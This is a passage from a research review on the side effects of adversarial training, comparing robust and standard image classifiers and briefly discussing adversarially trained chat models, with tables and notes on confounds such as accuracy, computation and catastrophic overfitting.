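Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can substantially alter the confidence that ordinary chat models state, and that common defences help little. A comparison of models' stated confidence should therefore use several wordings of each question. Researchers would also have to report refusals separately, because calibration can't be measured on questions a model refuses to answer.

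### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

The robust image classifiers usually learned everything from attacked images, whereas the chat models had already learned language, facts and how to refuse before adversarial training began. Xhonneux and colleagues then trained only small sets of added weights. A typical CAT run had 780 steps, each with about eight harmful requests and seven times as many ordinary ones, so the model saw only about 6,000 attacked examples. Training this short and narrow would probably have few side effects even if full adversarial training had many.

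Comparing an adversarially trained model with the model it started from holds architecture, size and earlier training fixed. But the adversarially trained model has also had extra training on different data, so the attacks may not explain every difference between the two. The better comparison is with a copy fine-tuned on the same data for the same number of steps without perturbations, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal-training control.

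Xhonneux and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test their chat models for several properties studied in image classifiers. They did not examine whether gradients became better at showing which words a model relies on, whether people could use those gradients to predict its answers, or whether the models became better starting points for learning new tasks. Their general benchmarks cover many subjects but mostly contain familiar kinds of question, and neither group compared performance on ordinary text with performance on misspelled or unusual text. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is also unclear whether much larger models would show the same side effects.

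## Eleven matched pairs, and what fixed size leaves uncontrolled

Most of the experiments so far measured one or two side effects, each on its own set of networks. Hesse and colleagues measured several on the same networks. They took eleven adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers published by other researchers and compared each with a standard classifier of the same architecture. This comparison shows what changes at fixed size more clearly than any single experiment does, but such changes are hard to attribute to robustness because the networks in a pair also differ in other ways.

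### Average results

Both groups of networks have 86 million parameters on average. The last column gives a p-value for each difference, and a smaller value means that chance is a less likely explanation.

| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | below 0.05 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.12 | 0.52 | below 0.05 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | above 0.2 |
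| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 | above 0.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | below 0.2 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | below 0.1 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | below 0.05 |

Adversarial robustness here combines accuracy under two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and ten-step PGD, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Out-of-domain robustness combines accuracy on five sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and artistic versions of objects. Class balance is higher when accuracy and confidence vary less across classes.

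Shape bias comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that follow the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 0.96, according to Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

Only the changes in accuracy, adversarial robustness and shape bias are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Each of these changes also had the same direction in every pair. Shape bias rose by at least 0.37 each time, so this result does not depend on a few unusual networks.

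The small drop in corruption robustness, which occurred in ten of the eleven pairs, is probably real too, despite its p-value. Two standard networks appear in two pairs each, so there are only nine distinct architectures, and corruption robustness fell in eight of them. If adversarial training had no effect, at least eight of nine would move in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Hesse and colleagues say only that they used a t-test, and one that ignores the pairing could easily miss a drop like this, because corruption robustness varies much more between architectures than within a pair.

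### The out-of-domain result

Hesse and colleagues list better out-of-domain robustness among the benefits of adversarial training, but their evidence is weak because all three robustness scores are fractions of clean accuracy. A network that correctly classifies 80% of ordinary images and 40% of sketches scores 0.50 on sketches. If its accuracy falls to 60% on ordinary images and 36% on sketches, its score rises to 0.60, although it gets fewer sketches right.

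Multiplying each score by clean accuracy removes this effect. The standard networks' accuracy on the unusual images is about 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.49, and the adversarially trained networks' is about 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.47. So on average, adversarial training made the networks slightly less accurate on these images.

The change in relative score also varied between pairs, with a rise in six, a fall in four and no change in one. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, appears in two pairs, each with an adversarially trained version from a different research group. These two versions have almost the same accuracy (0.78 and 0.77) and the same adversarial robustness (0.59), but one has an out-of-domain score of 0.86 and the other 0.49. The standard version scores 0.67, so adversarial training seems very helpful or very harmful depending on which version one picks.

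The group with the worse ConvNeXt-L had the better score for ConvNeXt-B, a smaller network of the same family (0.80 compared with 0.62), so the difference between the ConvNeXt-L scores isn't simply due to one group having a better training method. It may be partly because the score is a geometric mean, which a single very low value can pull down a long way. If one version of ConvNeXt-L were 17 times less accurate than the other on one of the five image sets, and equally accurate on the rest, that would account for the whole difference. Separate results for each image set would show whether this happened.

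### The opposite correlation across all models

Accuracy fell in all eleven pairs. Yet across all 326 models that Hesse and colleagues tested, accuracy and adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.44. They took this correlation as evidence against the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Only 12 of the 326 models are adversarially trained, so the correlation mostly reflects differences among standard models. Newer models tend to have better architectures and more training data, which can improve both accuracy and robustness. For example, the standard ResNet50 has an accuracy of 0.76 and an adversarial robustness of 0.03, while MaxViT-b, a more recent transformer, has 0.85 and 0.42. Adversarial training of ResNet50 itself raises its robustness to 0.36 but lowers its accuracy to 0.64. Someone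 who adversarially trains a given network should expect its robustness to rise and its accuracy to fall.

Many of the models in this correlation are also only slightly robust. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurement with AutoAttack, robustness fell below 0.1 for nearly all the models without adversarial training. The models stayed in a fairly similar order and the significant correlations remained, but these correlations largely reflect small differences among networks that a good attack can defeat.

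Among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and robustness. The choice of models also affects how adversarial robustness correlates with other properties. Across all 326 models, it had no significant correlation with corruption robustness (0.01) or out-of-domain robustness (−0.08). In a smaller set chosen to resemble the models in an earlier study, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69.

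Gavrikov and Keuper avoided differences in architecture by testing 48 networks that were all ResNet-50s. These included networks trained adversarially at several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, with various kinds of data augmentation, or with improved recipes for ordinary training. They excluded any network trained on extra data and prepared the test images the same way for all of them.

Many correlations from earlier studies disappeared in this collection. Accuracy under PGD attacks was unrelated to accuracy on most other benchmarks. With the architecture held fixed, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, whereas the correlation across Hesse and colleagues' 326 models was positive (0.26).

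Adversarially trained networks also often followed different trends from the other networks, so a correlation within one group could weaken or reverse in the other. This suggests that adversarial training does more than move a network along a single scale of robustness. Two networks with the same architecture may have similar scores on one measure for different reasons.

### What a matched pair estimates

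If the two networks in a matched pair differ only in whether they had adversarial training, the difference in their results is the effect of that training. A developer deciding whether to use adversarial training needs to know this total effect, including anything that follows from lower accuracy.

Whether robustness itself improves another property is a harder question. Suppose adversarial training raises robustness by ΔR and changes some other property, such as shape bias, by ΔY. In the simplest linear model,

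$$\Delta Y = b\,\Delta R + c$$

where b is the effect of each unit of robustness and c is the effect of everything else that the training changes. A pair measures ΔY and ΔR but cannot separate b from c.

In the eleven pairs, shape bias rose by 0.43 and adversarial robustness by 0.40, which fits three accounts equally well. If robustness were the only cause, c would be zero and b would be about 1.1. If the training raised shape bias by 0.20 in other ways, c would be 0.20 and b would be about 0.6. If robustness had no effect on shape bias, c would be 0.43 and b would be zero.

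Treating the effect of adversarial training as the effect of robustness assumes that c is zero, meaning that the training affects the other property only through robustness. Statisticians call this an exclusion restriction. More pairs of the same kind would estimate the average difference more precisely but would not test this assumption.

Randomly assigning networks to the two kinds of training would not solve the problem either. Researchers can choose a training method, but they cannot set robustness directly, because it results from everything the network has learned. At best, they can find out what else adversarial training changes and look for comparisons in which those things stay the same.

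### Matching on accuracy

Lower accuracy is the most obvious of these other changes. A network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images is likely to differ in calibration, class balance and reliance on backgrounds, whatever caused the mistakes. One remedy is to compare the adversarially trained networks with standard networks that are no more accurate.

Hesse and colleagues' list of models allows a rough version of this comparison. Four standard networks (VGG19 with batch normalization, DenseNet121, MobileNetV3-L and a small RegNet) have an accuracy of 0.74, the same as the average for the adversarially trained networks. The table lists their average scores alongside those of the eleven pairs.

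| Measure | Standard, same architecture | Adversarially trained | Standard, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.0021 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.21 |

Adversarially trained networks have better corruption robustness and class balance than these networks, but do worse on both than their standard partners of the same architecture. Class balance rises with accuracy across the collection (correlation 0.53), so its drop within pairs may just accompany the drop in accuracy. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the adversarially trained networks' shape bias, which is far higher than in either standard group.

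These four networks are also a poor control because matching on accuracy brings back the differences in size and architecture that the pairs removed. Three of them have fewer than ten million parameters, and they are older designs than most of the networks in the pairs.

To match both architecture and accuracy, researchers would have to make a standard network less accurate on purpose, for example with early stopping, fewer training images or wrong labels. But each of these has side effects, and wrong labels would probably make the network less confident as well as less accurate. It would therefore be best to compare the adversarially trained network with several of these networks, and to trust a difference only if it differs from all of them in the same way.

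Adversarial training also often prevents a network from fitting some mislabelled and atypical training images, as Sanyal and colleagues found. This could affect calibration or class balance even if resistance to attacks had no effect on either. A standard network with the same test accuracy may still fit its training images much better, so researchers should compare training accuracy as well as test accuracy. Stopping the standard network's training early is useful here because it usually lowers both.

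### Computation and the rest of the recipe

Adversarial training also takes more computation. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) notes that the amount rises linearly with the number of attack steps. With ten steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations, so a hundred passes through the data take as much computation as 1,100 passes of ordinary training.

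Hesse and colleagues' study gives an indication of how much the extra computation could matter, because it includes 19 architectures trained with three similar recipes, A1, A2 and A3. None of the recipes uses adversarial examples, and they differ mainly in length, at 600, 300 and 100 passes through the data. Average shape bias was 0.17 after 100 passes, 0.25 after 300 and 0.27 after 600. Training for six times as long raised it by 0.10, and the last doubling added only 0.02 of that. Eleven times as much computation would probably not add much more, so computation alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.43.

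Computation is harder to rule out as the cause of smaller effects, such as the one on calibration. Average calibration error was 0.0048 with A3 and 0.0030 with A1, a difference of 0.0018. This is larger than the 0.0012 difference between standard and adversarially trained networks in the eleven pairs.

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into finding harder images rather than extra weight updates. A standard network trained with the same total computation would therefore get many more updates, while one trained with the same number of updates would use much less computation. For a fair comparison, researchers could train both standard networks, as Liu and colleagues did with language models.

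Other parts of the training recipe also differ within the pairs. Six of the eleven adversarially trained networks come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which found that stronger pre-training on unaltered images, heavier data augmentation and longer training all improved adversarial robustness. Any of these could affect other properties, and the standard partners did not necessarily have the same training. The same paper improved some networks by replacing the first layer, which divides the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. Hesse and colleagues allowed minor modifications within a pair, so some architectures may not match exactly.

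Salman and colleagues' plain recipe avoids most of these differences, but they supplied only two of the eleven robust networks. A cleaner set of pairs would use one recipe for every architecture, with the attack as the only difference.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Another way to separate b from c is to make networks robust by some other method. That method will have its own side effects, but they are unlikely to match those of adversarial training. If shape bias rises with robustness under both methods, robustness becomes a more plausible cause.

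The A1 to A3 recipes seem at first to provide such a test. The table compares them with the older standard recipes for the same 19 architectures.

| Measure | Older recipes | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Robustness, one-step attack and PGD | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Robustness, AutoAttack | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
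| Out-of-domain robustness | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Shape bias | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With A1, robustness to the one-step attack and PGD rose by 0.35, almost as much as with adversarial training, and accuracy did not fall. Shape bias barely changed, although the estimate of b with c at zero would predict a rise of about 0.38. Out-of-domain robustness dropped sharply. If these networks were really robust, this would be strong evidence that adversarial robustness improves neither shape bias nor out-of-domain robustness, and that adversarial training raises shape bias through some other effect.

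The AutoAttack results rule out this reading. A1 raised robustness under AutoAttack only from 0.03 to 0.05, while adversarial training raised it from 0.04 to 0.68 in the eleven pairs. Hesse and colleagues do not state their AutoAttack budget, but it was presumably smaller than in their main test, because the adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack (0.68) than under the weaker attacks (0.52). The A1 networks therefore failed even though the attacker could probably change the input less.

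Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for most of the gain than the one Hesse and colleagues suggested, that the newer recipes increase the distance between images and decision boundaries. A greater distance would also make AutoAttack less successful, so it cannot explain most of the gain. The two measures agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. A gain of 0.35 under one and 0.02 under the other would lead to very different conclusions about whether A1 makes networks robust, although Hesse and colleagues concluded that the measures generally agree.

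The corruption scores are also suspicious. The A1 networks have a score of 0.06 and an accuracy of 0.80, which means they classified only about 5% of corrupted images correctly. A few networks trained with older recipes show the same odd combination. RegNet-Y-4GF has a corruption score of 0.02 and an adversarial robustness of 0.17, while the slightly smaller and slightly larger networks in its family both have corruption scores above 0.5 and a robustness of 0.03. It would be strange for one network to differ so much from its neighbours.

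One possible cause is inconsistent preparation of the test images, which Gavrikov and Keuper found in some earlier studies. The shape-bias figures seem more reliable, since Gavrikov and Keuper measured 0.13 for ResNet-50 with the A3 recipe and Hesse and colleagues measured 0.14. Someone should repeat the corruption and out-of-domain tests before drawing conclusions from them.

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, used a different method without attacks. Each wave pattern in an image has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). They trained one ResNet-50 on images that kept their original phases but had the same amplitude for every wave, and another on a mixture of ordinary images and images with amplitudes taken from other photographs.

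| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Original phases, equal amplitudes | 87.2% | 15.2% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary and swapped amplitudes | 93.8% | 0.6% | 87.4% |

The first change raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it on corrupted images. The second raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.2 points but left almost no adversarial robustness. So in these networks, the two kinds of robustness did not depend on each other. This evidence is limited because 15% is not very robust, and the A1 results show how misleading it can be to test with PGD alone.

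Gradient penalties and randomized smoothing are more promising for this purpose because both can produce substantial robustness. Researchers could use each method to make networks of one architecture equally robust, check the robustness with AutoAttack where possible, and then measure shape bias, calibration and class balance. If a property changed by the same amount each time, the particular way of altering the training images could not be the cause. Reduced sensitivity to small changes could still be the cause, since all these methods produce it, but that is nearly what robustness means.

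### Failed adversarial training as a placebo

A placebo control for adversarial training would be a network that trained on attacked images, with the same recipe and amount of computation, but did not become robust. Some failed training runs come close to this.

The failures occur when researchers save computation by using the one-step fast gradient sign method instead of PGD. The network may become more robust for a while and then quickly lose that robustness. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting and describes accuracy under PGD suddenly dropping to 0%, even on the training images. The network has overfitted to the weak attack rather than to the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives the example of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around the thirteenth pass through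 the data, its accuracy under PGD fell abruptly, while its accuracy under the one-step attack jumped.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer with the one-step attack for 100 passes. Just before it collapsed, at pass 43, it was only 0.8% less robust under PGD than a network trained with their gradient penalty. At pass 57 it still had 52% accuracy under the one-step attack, but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD.

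The collapse allows a comparison within a single run. Researchers could save the network shortly before and after it, then measure shape bias, calibration and accuracy on corrupted images. The two saved versions would have the same architecture, data and recipe, and nearly the same amount of training. If shape bias stayed high after the robustness disappeared, it could persist without robustness. A drop in shape bias at the same moment would make it much less likely that extra computation or exposure to altered images alone explains the bias.

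A second comparison would use two complete runs, one that collapses and one that does not. *Fast is better than free* lists choices that make collapse more likely, such as too large a step size, and shows that stopping early can rescue some runs. Tan and colleagues report that their method of swapping amplitudes between ordinary and attacked images also prevents collapse, but it changes the training images.

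Changing the perturbation budget is another way to control whether a run fails. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, with the one-step attack. Training stayed stable at budgets below 16 when it changed only small added modules, and at budgets below 24 when it changed only the network's bias terms. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same photographs collapsed at a budget of 8. Researchers could therefore train one network just below the budget at which training fails and another just above it. The attacks would be nearly the same size, but only one network would end up robust.

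A collapsed network is an imperfect control because the collapse changes more than robustness. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* describes how the loss becomes sharply nonlinear around each image during the collapse. The one-step attack assumes a nearly linear loss, so it stops finding the changes that would fool the network, and the training images become easier. Readable gradients might disappear for this reason even if they had nothing to do with robustness. The collapse can also change clean accuracy, so researchers would have to measure that too.

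A network trained with random changes of the same size, like those Feather and colleagues used in their metamer experiments, is a simpler control, but it is never trained on images chosen to fool it. A collapsed run was trained on many such images and became robust before it failed, so it can show whether a side effect remains after the robustness is lost.
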